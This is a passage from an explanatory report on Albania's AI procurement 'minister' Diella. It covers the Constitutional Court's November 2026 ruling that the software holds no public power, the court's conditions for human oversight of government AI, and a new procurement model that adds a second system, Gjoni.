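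Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the arrangement in the Constitutional Court. In a decision published on 9 November 2026, the court rejected their request without ruling on the merits, according to 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026). It reasoned that the presidential decrees behind the post had not made Diella a minister, because Diella is a software platform with no legal personality. It added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, so responsibility stays with the official who legally holds that power. Two judges dissented because they thought the court should have decided the case, since a minister must be a human who bears political and legal responsibility.

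The court also listed conditions for using AI in government, including a clear legal basis and human oversight. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that institutions must also be able to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data. These conditions closely resemble the ones Caputo draws from American law. One judge agreed with the result but objected that the court had gone beyond what the parties asked it to decide.

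Rama has since changed the plan. Vizion Plus' *Prezantohet modeli i ri i Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that he attended the presentation of a new model for centralised procurement on 17 November 2026. A second AI system, Gjoni, will join Diella and focus on particular procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original idea, losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. Work on the new system is only beginning, and under the court's reasoning the officials who hold the power to award contracts by law still keep it.
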